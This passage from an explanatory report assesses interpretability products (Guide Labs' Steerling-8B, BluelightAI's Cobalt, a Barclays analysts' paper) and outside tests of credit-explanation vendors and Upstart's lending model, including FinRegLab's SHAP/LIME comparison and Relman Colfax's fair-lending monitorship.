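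*Beyond the Black Box*, an outside study, tested Evo 2 without Goodfire's probe on variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood-vessel disorder. It reports an AUROC of 0.797, but only 13 of the 309 variants were classed as benign, so the confidence interval is wide (0.656 to 0.921). On 39 variants that several tools had scored, Evo 2's AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense. A geneticist could look up EVEE's scores for the same variants, where ClinVar lists them, to see how much Goodfire's probe improves on Evo 2 alone.

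## Guide Labs, BluelightAI and Barclays: interpretable models and in-house tools

Guide Labs' language model computes its output by adding up contributions from concepts, many of them named, whereas the predictions and explanations of Goodfire's EVEE come from separate probes. BluelightAI sells banks and insurers custom models and software for exploring a model's internal activity. Two analysts at Barclays have experimented with similar tools built from free components. A regulated firm could use any of these approaches, but each shows it a different part of the model.

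### A language model that adds up concepts

Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in seed funding to build models that people can audit. It gives the example of a loan officer checking whether a model relies unfairly on an applicant's race or gender. The firm's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 paper that introduced the randomisation test Lexsi Labs misnamed. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. It has since launched Clarity, a platform that runs a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions.

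A language model normally passes text through many layers and ends up with a long list of numbers for each position. A final step turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model favors tokens with high scores. In Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the firm describes a "concept module" that it inserts just before this final step. The module rewrites the list, 4,096 numbers long, as the sum of three parts. The first comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets", and the second from 101,196 concepts that the model found by itself and that have no names. The third is a remainder, which is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Because the final step is linear, each token's score splits in the same way:

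score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose Steerling summarizes a loan application and gives the word "risky" a score of 8. The software might trace 4 points to a concept for debt, 2 to one for irregular work, 1 to unnamed concepts and 1 to the remainder. Removing the debt contribution at this step lowers the score by exactly 4. Attribution software such as DLBacktrace can't guarantee such an exact change. But as with attribution scores, a correct total proves little, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over.

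Guide Labs had to name its concepts before training began. Mistral Small, a free language model, tagged 44 million passages of text. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and Mistral Small named each concept. A smaller model then labeled the full training text, passage by passage. Training penalized Steerling whenever its concepts did not match these labels.

### The part without names

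Guide Labs publishes one figure for how much of the output the concepts explain. It adds up the sizes of the three parts, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculates the share that is not remainder. The finished model averages 87.6%, and the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives "over 84%". This figure counts unnamed concepts as explained, and it counts contributions in full even when they cancel out. All three of these invented cases would score 88%:

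| Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the second case, a loan officer could read the reasons for only an eighth of the score. In the third, the concepts cancel each other out and the remainder supplies the whole score. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the score comes from the named concepts alone.

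The remainder also seems to matter for the model's ability. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a design without one, in which "every prediction must go through concepts". But when Guide Labs trained small models both ways, those without a remainder were clearly worse. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible ending to a passage, they scored about 31%, compared with 36% for models with a remainder and 25% for guessing. The firm kept the remainder, but reported in its release announcement that removing it from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but in a multiple-choice test the right option only has to score highest, so the result may not carry over to free text such as a loan summary.

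Even without a remainder, Steerling would be transparent only at its last step. The concept module comes after 32 conventional layers, which determine which concepts become active. If those layers activate a concept for unreliability because the applicant has a foreign surname, the list of concepts will show unreliability but may not show the surname. Steerling can also trace its output to words in the prompt by comparing each word with a blank marker that it learned to treat as missing information. This gives the loan officer a second chance to notice the surname.

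Guide Labs warns of a related problem called concept leakage, in which a concept labeled "sports", for example, also carries information about gender. The software would then calculate the concept's effect correctly but describe it wrongly. In a forum discussion of the *Steerling-8B* release, a commenter objected that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection is wrong about the last step, where the concepts change the scores directly. But the commenter is right to distrust the labels, because a concept can match its label without showing what led the model to activate it.

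Most of the concepts are topics, which limits their use as reasons. Guide Labs shows Steerling answering someone who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one passage of the answer, the strongest concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Retail Speculative Trading" and "Small Number Representations". They describe what the passage is about but not why the model advises spreading the money, so a lender could not put such a list in a refusal letter.

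### Names and sources

To test its concept names, Guide Labs showed nine annotators only the words most typical of a concept and asked them to name it. The annotators judged the words to be a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators gave the automatic names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

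This is good evidence that the names fit the labeled text. To test whether they also fit the concepts inside the trained model, Guide Labs relied on Mistral Small as an LLM judge, which gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5. Mistral Small had also tagged the text and named the concepts, so it was partly evaluating its own output. Steerling's AUROC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text has a similar weakness, because the correct answers came from the firm's own labeling model.

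The claim about training data is weaker. To find the sources of a passage, the software converts it into a list of numbers and retrieves the most similar of about 11 billion training passages. Guide Labs describes this in its paper as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Adebayo (2024) is less careful in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a marketing essay updated in March 2026 that promises "full training data traceability". If Steerling misstates a lending rule, the search may find a training passage on the same rule, but the error could have come from somewhere else. Guide Labs tested the index by searching for 1,000 passages already in it, and 96.8% appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't measure whether the retrieved text influenced the output.

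### Accuracy, cost and control

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. It beats Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but trails Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs says it scores within about 10% of its peers, which is roughly true of their average. But the two models it beats date from 2023, and even the stronger ones are old by December 2026. A bank that chose Steerling over a current model would get a much less capable one.

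Concepts may not be the main reason for the gap, since the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The concept module adds only about 4% to the parameters. A fairer test compares otherwise identical models with and without the module. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes for two types of language model, and the accuracy curves almost overlapped. Guide Labs later repeated the comparison across a wider range and again found a small drop in performance that did not grow with size. The largest of those runs used about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling-8B, so any estimate of the drop at full size is an extrapolation.

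Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the concepts to fix a model as well as to audit it. Staff would find the concepts behind a harmful output and suppress them without retraining the model. The evidence for control is mixed. In one test, the researchers tried to make the model write about 72 randomly chosen concepts, and Mistral Small graded the text both for the concept and for quality. On an early version of Steerling, boosting the concept inside the model scored 1.02 out of 2, while describing it in the prompt scored 1.16. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers boosted them. After special training, boosting scored 1.15, about the same as prompting had scored on the early version. The results for the finished model don't include a prompt comparison.

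### BluelightAI: the shape of a model's behavior

Gunnar Carlsson, a Stanford mathematician who helped invent topological data analysis, founded BluelightAI in 2022. Its main product is Cobalt, a Python package for examining AI models. The firm also offers to build custom models for lending, debt collection, fraud detection or money-laundering checks, with Cobalt as the tool for examining them.

*Topological data analysis* (TDA) studies the shape of a data set by linking points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually raising that limit to see which points connect. For example, six borrowers might have debts of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000. If the software links borrowers whose debts differ by up to $1,000, they form two groups of three. The groups stay separate until the limit reaches $7,000, when the third borrower connects to the fourth.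 A pattern that persists across such a wide range of limits is probably real, while one that appears at a single limit may be noise. TDA can also find loops, such as the one formed by linking each day of the week to the next, which a method that only sorts points into groups would miss.

Two groups among six debts are easy to see, but a language model's internal activity has thousands of numbers per case. BluelightAI first breaks this activity into learned features. It uses SAEs and *cross-layer transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate a model's layers with only a few features active at a time. Cobalt can then relate a model's inputs, features and decisions to one another.

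Suppose a fraud model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a 5% error rate that looks tolerable. If 12 of those mistakes fall within a group of 40 cases that the model represents in similar ways, the error rate in that group is 30%. An analyst could check which features distinguish the group and perhaps find that all 40 cases are claims translated from another language. The tool is useful here because the overall error rate hides the problem, and the analyst might not have thought to test translated claims separately.

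TDA requires someone to decide which data points count as near each other, so BluelightAI's claim that it works "without imposing assumptions" goes too far. If an analyst measures debts in dollars and time at an address in years, debts will dominate the comparison, and different units would produce different groups. A buyer should also check whether Cobalt finds more than ordinary clustering does, or more than a simple decision tree that searches for groups with many errors.

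### "Verify, not just trust"

BluelightAI says its methods give compliance teams interpretability they can "verify, not just trust". On its home page, the company describes the mathematics but gives no measurements. It also promises "a direct read" of what the model computed, but SAEs and transcoders only approximate a model's activity, so they too leave some of it unexplained. Guide Labs, which sells a rival approach, cites 2026 research by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs trained from different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some tests. BluelightAI may have answers to these problems, but to verify an explanation, a compliance team would need to switch off the features it names and check that the decision changes as predicted.

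BluelightAI's offer does include a proper test. The company runs its custom model in "shadow mode", processing live cases alongside the client's existing system without affecting them. The client then compares the accuracy of the two before committing. This comparison uses the client's own data and a sensible baseline, which few vendors discussed so far offer. It would show whether the new model is more accurate, but not whether its explanations are faithful.

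A version of the firm's website lists DARPA, Stanford University, Mitsui, Magic Leap and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency under "Trusted By". None is a bank or an insurer in the ordinary sense, although the firm says it works with teams in both industries. DARPA may appear only because it funds research. The list gives no measured results, such as an insurer closing 20% more fraud alerts automatically while missing no more fraud than before.

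### Two analysts at Barclays

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025), by Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, applies interpretability tools to financial text. It has the same main title as the genetics study described above. Tatsat and Shater write in their own names, not for the bank. They believe theirs is the first such work in finance, but *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already covered applications to financial services.

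Tatsat and Shater used two small, free models, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2B, with SAEs that Google had published for Gemma. In their largest experiment, they asked Gemma to rate news sentences that people had already labeled by what each meant for a company's financial health, from very positive to very negative. They then repeated the test while strengthening an SAE feature related to credit risk. The number of "very positive" sentences that Gemma rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral sentences that it wrongly rated "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36.

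That is a large improvement, but the only baseline is the unmodified model. Tatsat and Shater say their method could replace a prompt such as "Analyze from a credit risk perspective", yet they don't report trying that prompt. They also don't compare the method with a probe or a small fine-tuned model, the kind of baseline that matched Goodfire's SAE probe at Rakuten. They don't strengthen an unrelated feature either, to test whether the gain depends on the feature's connection to credit risk.

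The other experiments are closer to demonstrations:

- **Biased language.** The researchers picked out features that respond to biased statements and flagged any loan text in which these made up a large share of the active features. They show five invented sentences. The three flagged ones scored 36% to 41%, and the two approved ones 25% and 28%. A search for "female" and "mother" would have flagged the same three. It is also odd that bias features made up a quarter of the activity for a sentence about income and debt ratios.
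- **False statements.** If two finance features account for less than 20% of Gemma's activity, the software looks up official filings before answering. The paper shows one question, on the deadline for a US securities form. The answer was four business days both with and without the lookup, though the lookup added detail and a source. The signal measures whether a text is about finance, so a confident falsehood about finance could pass.
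- **Share prices.** A decision tree used SAE features of news headlines to predict whether a share would rise or fall. The researchers say they measured its F1 score, but the text does not give it.
- **Tracing a prediction.** The researchers copied internal activity between two runs of GPT-2 to find which components matter. In their printed example, the two prompts differ only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease", which is the word the model has to predict. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activity before that word would be identical in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. The actual experiment must have differed from this description.

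None of this shows that Barclays relies on such tools. Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that they were not yet widely used in real financial systems. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast for the trade publication Risk.net, presents the two analysts' method for monitoring AI.

### What a bank gains by building its own

A bank that builds its own tools can test them on confidential loan files and compare the results with what borrowers later did. Goodfire lacked this kind of access to confidential data at Rakuten. The bank's staff would also learn how the methods fail, which would help them question vendors. The bank's validation team should still choose the baselines, and it would probably have asked for the prompt missing from the Barclays paper.

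Even a bank with in-house expertise usually can't see the internal activity of a closed model it rents from a company such as OpenAI. It gets only the text of the answer, sometimes with probabilities for each word. The bank could run the same text through Gemma and examine Gemma's internal activity, much as Rakuten's filter uses a second model. This may catch a biased sentence or a customer's address, but it can't show why the rented model wrote what it did. The bank can test the rented model only by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, unless the supplier agrees to run the internal tests itself. The bank would then have to trust the supplier's account of the results.

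### What outsiders can rerun

| | Available | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Weights for research and evaluation; open-source code; notebooks for tracing output to concepts and prompt words | Tool for finding similar training text |
| BluelightAI | Cobalt as a Python package; an online demonstration on Qwen3, a family of free models | Clients' custom models and shadow-mode results |
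| Barclays paper | GPT-2, Gemma-2B and the published SAEs; the example sentences | The researchers' code and labeled news sentences |

Steerling is the easiest of the three to check. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running it on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. Guide Labs left the training-text search out of the download and asks interested users to get in touch. An outsider could use the rest to calculate how much of each score comes from named concepts alone. They could also test pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If Steerling's summary changes and no concept related to gender contributes to the change, gender is affecting the summary in a way the named concepts don't show. But the public weights are for the base model, so a bank using Clarity would have to repeat both tests on the version it pays for.

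## Credit underwriting: two outside tests of vendors' claims

Nearly all the evidence about the firms described so far comes from the firms themselves. In US consumer lending, outsiders have twice had enough access to produce better evidence. A nonprofit and two Stanford professors gave seven vendors the same credit models and compared the vendors' explanations. A law firm spent more than three years monitoring the lending model of Upstart, which sells AI underwriting to banks. Both tests covered models that take tables of figures as input, and such models are much easier to check than language models.

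### How SHAP and LIME explain a score

Most vendors in the first test used SHAP, an attribution method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP uses the rule to divide a model's prediction among its inputs.

Take the borrower whose estimated risk is 14% when the average is 6%, and suppose the model uses only debts and length of residence. SHAP needs to know what the model would predict if it lacked one of them. The software can't simply delete an input, so it fills the gap with other applicants' values and averages the results:

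| What the model knows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 6% |
| Debts only | 10% |
| Residence only | 7% |
| Both | 14% |

If the software reveals debts first, they add 4 points and residence then adds another 4. If it reveals residence first, residence adds 1 point and debts add 7. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives debts 5.5 points and residence 2.5. The scores add up to 8, the gap between this borrower and the average.

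In this example, a short residence matters more for someone with heavy debts. That combined effect is worth 3 points, and SHAP splits it equally between the two inputs. The equal split is a convention and doesn't correspond to anything inside the model. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with every extra input, so for a model with hundreds of inputs the software has to approximate.

LIME generates hypothetical applicants similar to the borrower, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, counting those most similar to the borrower most heavily. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the inputs, so LIME works best when the model is roughly linear near that borrower.

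### Seven vendors and one set of models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools from Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, ran the project with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. FinRegLab published the report in April 2022 and an expanded version in July 2023. Blattner and colleagues said they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending.

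The researchers used a national credit bureau's records on people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, and built four models to predict who would default within two years. Two were simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs. The other two, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees), used all 652 inputs. Four of the vendors also built their own models from the same data.

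The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model rated above a 10% risk of default and treated them as refused. For each one, five vendors had to name the four inputs that drove the refusal, because US refusal letters normally give no more than four reasons. The researchers also ran four versions of SHAP and LIME that they had set up themselves from free software.

The credit bureau insisted on hiding the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate the results into the phrases that applicants read. The study therefore covers only the first step in preparing a refusal letter, identifying the inputs behind the decision. A lender can still choose the wrong stock phrase for a correctly identified input.

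### Did the named reasons move the score?

Blattner and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse both applicants. Second, they changed the four inputs, in a favorable direction where possible, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. The table gives average results for the two complex models.

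| How the tool chose four inputs | Lookalikes the model accepts | Change in estimated risk | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly identified inputs that affected how risky applicants looked. They also beat a harder baseline, in which the researchers changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. LIME did little better than chance, and changing the inputs it named made applicants look slightly riskier on average.

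The remaining two tools also used SHAP, but ranked inputs by the size of their scores and ignored whether each input had raised or lowered the risk. With these tools, the model accepted about 19% of the lookalikes, on the study's averages. This one setting, which a buyer might never ask about, made a refusal explanation several times worse. DLBacktrace's default mode similarly ignores signs.

The ranking was less clear for the logistic regression. Changing the inputs that LIME identified lowered the estimated risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for the better SHAP tools. SHAP still did better on lookalikes. A vendor that demonstrates its product only on a simple model may therefore be hiding a weakness.

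Neither test can prove that a tool found the true reasons, because nobody knows what they were. The researchers could only compare the tools with one another and with the baselines. The lookalike test is also fairly easy to pass. Someone with many late payments is likely to be refused whichever measure of late payment the tool names, so a tool can pass by naming a measure closely related to the real cause.

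Even the best tools left 85% or more of the refusals in place, partly because many of these applicants were far above the 10% limit, but mainly because the complex models use hundreds of inputs. If a model counts payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, improving only one of those counts does little because the others still indicate late payment. This is a problem for lenders, who must by law give the principal reasons for a refusal, because a model with 652 inputs may not have four that are important enough to count as principal reasons. Grouping related inputs before choosing the reasons would probably help. Blattner and colleagues suggest this but did not test it directly.

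### How far the tools disagreed

Suppose two lenders use the same complex model but different explanation software, and both refuse the same person. The study's figures show how similar the two lists of four reasons would be:

| Pairs of tools, complex models | Same input | Same type of information (14 types) | Same loan product (4 types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four best SHAP tools | 1.8 of 4 | 2.3 of 4 | 3.1 of 4 |
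| LIME tools | 0.3 of 4 | 1.5 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| All tools | 0.7 of 4 | 1.5 of 4 | 3.5 of 4 |

Blattner and colleagues' table only weakly supports their claim that most of the disagreement among good tools on complex models disappears once related inputs are grouped. Sorting inputs into 14 types, such as "loan balance" or "severe delinquency", raises agreement among the best tools from 1.8 reasons to 2.3, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Agreement reaches 3.1 only when the categories are as broad as "credit card" or "mortgage". At that level, agreement is higher across all the tools, good and bad, than among the good ones alone, so it no longer helps much to distinguish good tools from bad. The inputs that the best tools named were more closely correlated than random pairs, but the average correlation was only about 0.45.

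Some disagreement is harmless, since two correct summaries of a complicated decision can stress different things. US rules have long let lenders choose among methods that give different reasons. But the applicant gets only one letter and can't tell whether another tool would have produced different reasons. Krishna and colleagues, whose 2022 work the study cites, found that explanation methods often disagree outside lending too, and that data scientists tend to resolve the disagreements by rules of thumb. Other researchers have shown that a model's owner can manipulate SHAP and LIME explanations, so a harmless-looking list of reasons does not prove that a model is harmless.

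A bank can measure the disagreement itself by running two well-tested tools on a few hundred past refusals. If the tools often give different main reasons for the same refusal, the bank should hesitate before sending either tool's reasons to customers.

### Advice for applicants and fairer models

The vendors' second task was to find changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. The law doesn't require this, but vendors of "explainable" products often seem to promise it. On average, the suggested changes worked for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with XGBoost and 27% with the larger neural network.

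The most successful tool on XGBoost worked for 98% of applicants, but it asked each of them to change an average of 235 inputs. A tool that kept to four changes worked for only 7%. About a quarter of the proposed changes to XGBoost inputs were unrealistic, being larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. The reasons for refusal also made poor advice, since for more than a third of applicants a vendor's list of reasons had no input in common with its list of suggested changes.

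Blattner and colleagues also asked whether the tools could help a lender reduce racial disparities. A common measure is the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate of a minority group divided by that of the majority. At one approval limit, the XGBoost model approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of non-Hispanic white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. The credit records did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

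Under the traditional legal test for disparate impact, a lender could defend a model that produced disparities if it served a real business need and there was no *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another model that met the need about as well with a smaller effect on the group. Several vendors tried the obvious way to look for one, which is to find the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, delete them and retrain. This mostly failed. The new models were often much less accurate and hardly any fairer, probably because the hundreds of remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

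Automated searches worked much better. In *adversarial debiasing*, for example, a second model detects disparities in the first one's output, and the first is corrected during training. Three automated methods, starting from XGBoost or a close copy, raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and the majority's by 2, 0 and 8 points. The first method's result would lift the ratio from 0.72 to about 0.83. The models also approved more people who went on to default. The gains largely held up on a second set of applicants with a higher share of minorities.

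This is some of the clearest evidence that being able to explain a problem is different from being able to fix it. Some tools correctly identified the inputs behind the disparity, but a lender that acted on those results in the obvious way got a worse model. The methods that reduced the disparity did not require a list of its causes.

### What the vendors could take from the study

Buyers can't find out how any particular vendor performed. The researchers gave the firms code names and changed them from one part of the study to the next, so nobody can trace one firm's results throughout. The seven firms might not have taken part without this anonymity, but it means that Fiddler, Arthur and Zest AI can all say they joined an independent evaluation, however well or badly they did.

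The anonymous results show that the free tools the researchers set up did about as well as the commercial ones, and that the choice of method mattered more than who supplied it. The vendors' most accurate credit model had an AUROC of 0.871, the same as the XGBoost model the researchers built with standard free software. Hidden input names and limited time kept the vendors from using all their expertise, so their products may do better in a bank. A bank considering one of them can compare it with what a competent employee produces using free software.

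The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures supported the study. JPMorgan Chase, a large card lender, would benefit if regulators accepted complex models. The study's text is somewhat more encouraging than its tables, most noticeably on disagreement, but it includes the numbers readers need to dispute its interpretation.

### Upstart agrees to be monitored

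Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014. Its model estimates how likely borrowers are to default or repay early, using unusual data such as where they went to college. Partner banks and investors fund the loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged more to people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators sent the company questions.

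That December, Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organization) and the advocacy group appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with the data science company Sentrana and the statistical consultancy BLDS. BLDS has a commercial interest in the subject, since its expertise is the basis of SolasAI, one of the seven vendors in the FinRegLab study. That interest is relevant when weighing the monitor's recommendation that all lenders test their models for discrimination, but it doesn't undermine the measurements.

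Upstart gave the monitor far more information than outsiders normally get, including data on real applicants and borrowers, its variables and its methods for comparing models. Protecting trade secrets slowed the work, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the fourth and final report. The public versions of the reports leave out commercially sensitive details, such as the exact measure of accuracy, so readers must trust the monitor on some points, which is still much better than having to trust the vendor.

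Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, Upstart now treats the college as 10% above the overall average.

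### What the monitor found

The monitor, Relman Colfax, first checked whether any input was a *proxy*, meaning that it helped the model mainly by standing in for race, sex or age. It found no good evidence of proxies. But it tested inputs one at a time, and a complex model can combine two inputs that aren't proxies on their own into something that closely tracks race. Relman Colfax acknowledges that its method would miss this.

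Relman Colfax then compared outcomes, and treated an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter. If a model approves 60% of white applicants, for example, it must approve at least 54% of Black applicants to reach 0.90. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and was still below it in early 2022. No other group's ratio was that low. The firm notes that such gaps are common in credit models and do not by themselves show that a lender broke the law.

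The public summaries present the pricing results more favorably than the reports do. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". The monitor did find disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were below its threshold.

Upstart responded to the approval gap by saying that the whole industry has the problem and that its own model is "one of the most fair and inclusive in the market", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The first claim agrees with the monitor's experience. The second may also be true, but the monitor's work can't confirm it, because that would require running other lenders' models on the same applicants.

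Because of the gap in approvals, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It used software to retrain the model with many combinations of Upstart's inputs and settings, recording the accuracy and disparities each time. An alternative also had to pass ordinary validation and could not create a serious new disparity for another group. The search produced a model that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the alternative never went into use.

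### How much accuracy is a fairer model worth?

The parties could not agree on how accurate an alternative must be. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report, sets out the monitor's position in detail. Upstart tests a model by splitting its borrowers into groups, training on all but one group and measuring the error on the group left out, then repeating this for each group. The error is a little different every time, and the dispute is about what to do with that variation. Here is an invented example with five groups:

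| Group left out | Current model's error | Alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 486 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 |
| Average | 500 | 506 |

The monitor looks at how much the current model's results vary. With these figures, the average error is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the monitor accepts any alternative with an average error of up to 507. The alternative, at 506, passes. The monitor reasons that Upstart was willing to launch a model knowing that its error might turn out to be 507, so the company can hardly call 506 unacceptable.

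Upstart compares the two models group by group. The alternative is worse by 6 points in every group, so it is clearly less accurate and fails.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some groups of borrowers are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models equally, so it shouldn't excuse a difference between them. The monitor's range also depends on how many groups the tester uses, and a legal standard shouldn't become stricter because someone ran the test more times. For Upstart's real model, the range was 10 points with five groups, but the monitor calculated that it would be closer to 5 with fifteen, which would make the standard about twice as strict.

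But Upstart's method tests only whether a difference in accuracy is real, and the monitor was right to ask whether it is big enough to matter. With enough data, even a trivial loss of accuracy will be statistically significant. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders set a limit in advance, such as a 5% drop in their measure of accuracy, and accept any fairer model that stays within it. Some use the same limit to decide when to rebuild an aging model. This seems the best of the approaches, since a lender that tolerates a 5% drop in an aging model can't easily justify rejecting a model that is fairer to Black applicants over the same drop.

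Upstart does fairly well by that standard, though. According to a footnote in the third report, it normally wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model. Since it acts on gains of one or two points, its refusal to lose eight isn't obviously unreasonable. Upstart also argues that its position differs from a bank's because its investors pay for accurate predictions.

The monitor's best evidence comes from testing a standard model and a fairer one on later borrowers. It trained both on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first three months of 2019, its error was only 0.4 points higher, and it was more accurate than the standard model in two of the five groups. A difference that seems reliable in development may therefore matter little once the economy and the applicants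 change. But the test covered only one quarter and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor also used data from after 2018 to help choose the fairer model's inputs, which may have made that model look better than it was.

The final report adds that the alternative was practically indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default alone. The loss in accuracy appeared when the measure also included early repayment, which costs investors interest. If so, the parties were partly arguing about investors' returns rather than whether Black applicants could repay their loans. Protecting those returns may still be a legitimate business need, but it's a less sympathetic reason to refuse someone a loan.

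Neither side persuaded the other, and no court has settled the question. Relman Colfax warns that if an alternative must match the original exactly, lenders will hardly ever adopt one, and even elaborate testing may turn into "window-dressing". Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It now tests before every update, searches for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90, and has developed its own form of adversarial debiasing, which it uses mainly when the ratio is below 0.80, citing the cost. Upstart says its approach can bring substantial improvements, but the monitor did not check this. Similar methods did well in FinRegLab's tests, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that Upstart's version works.

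The monitorship changed how Upstart tests its model, but the public reports don't show that it changed how many Black applicants get loans. Finding out would require approval ratios for comparable applicants from before and after the changes.

### Zest AI's claims by the same standard

Zest AI sells software for building and running credit models. In the description it wrote for the FinRegLab study, it claims to help lenders make fairer and more accurate decisions and successfully underwrite people from underrepresented groups. When it announced that it was joining the study, it claimed to have "pioneered the use of machine learning in consumer credit underwriting" and to have seen great leaps in fairness and transparency.

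The study offers some support for the idea that a lender replacing a simple model doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and fairness. The researchers' XGBoost model was more accurate than their logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.820) and had a better adverse impact ratio (0.73 against 0.66). But Blattner and colleagues warn that their logistic regression was not meant to represent the models lenders already use, which have been through years of fairness reviews. Because of the code names, no result in the study is evidence for or against Zest.

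Three things make claims like these hard to verify, even for a lender that has the data. The first is that nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. About 45% of the people in the study's training data had no recorded outcome, and the monitor found the same gap at Upstart, whose model learns only from people it has already approved. A vendor that says its model can approve more people at the same risk is partly guessing about people who never got a loan. A lender could check by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but that costs money.

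The approval limit also affects the fairness figures. The adverse impact ratios in the study rose to about 0.8 when the researchers approved anyone with an estimated risk below a limit of 30% to 40%. A vendor could therefore report a large gain in fairness only because its client had started lending to riskier people, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the approval limit and the default rate.

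Finally, the customers may have changed. If a credit union starts using new software in the same year that it advertises in a new area, its approval rate for minorities may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Running the old and new models on the same applications would remove that problem. Upstart let outsiders make such comparisons and publish an unflattering result. Zest took part in an anonymous study, which is less open but still more than most vendors offer.

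### The law now asks for less

Both projects were based on the assumption that US lenders had a legal reason to look for less discriminatory models. Changes to Regulation B and the end of the 1997 guidance on credit scoring removed much of that reason in 2026. The monitor had cited the regulation's official commentary to support the claim that a lender must consider alternatives, and the guidance for the idea of replacing an input with a comparably predictive one that discriminates less.

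Home loans are different, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. States can also enforce their own discrimination laws. But for the personal loans on which Upstart built its business, a lender now has little federal reason to pay for such a search and may see a legal risk in one. Some automated methods use estimates of applicants' race during training. Blattner and colleagues found that lenders already worried that regulators might treat this as intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. When disparate impact claims were possible, lenders also had to consider the legal risk of not searching.

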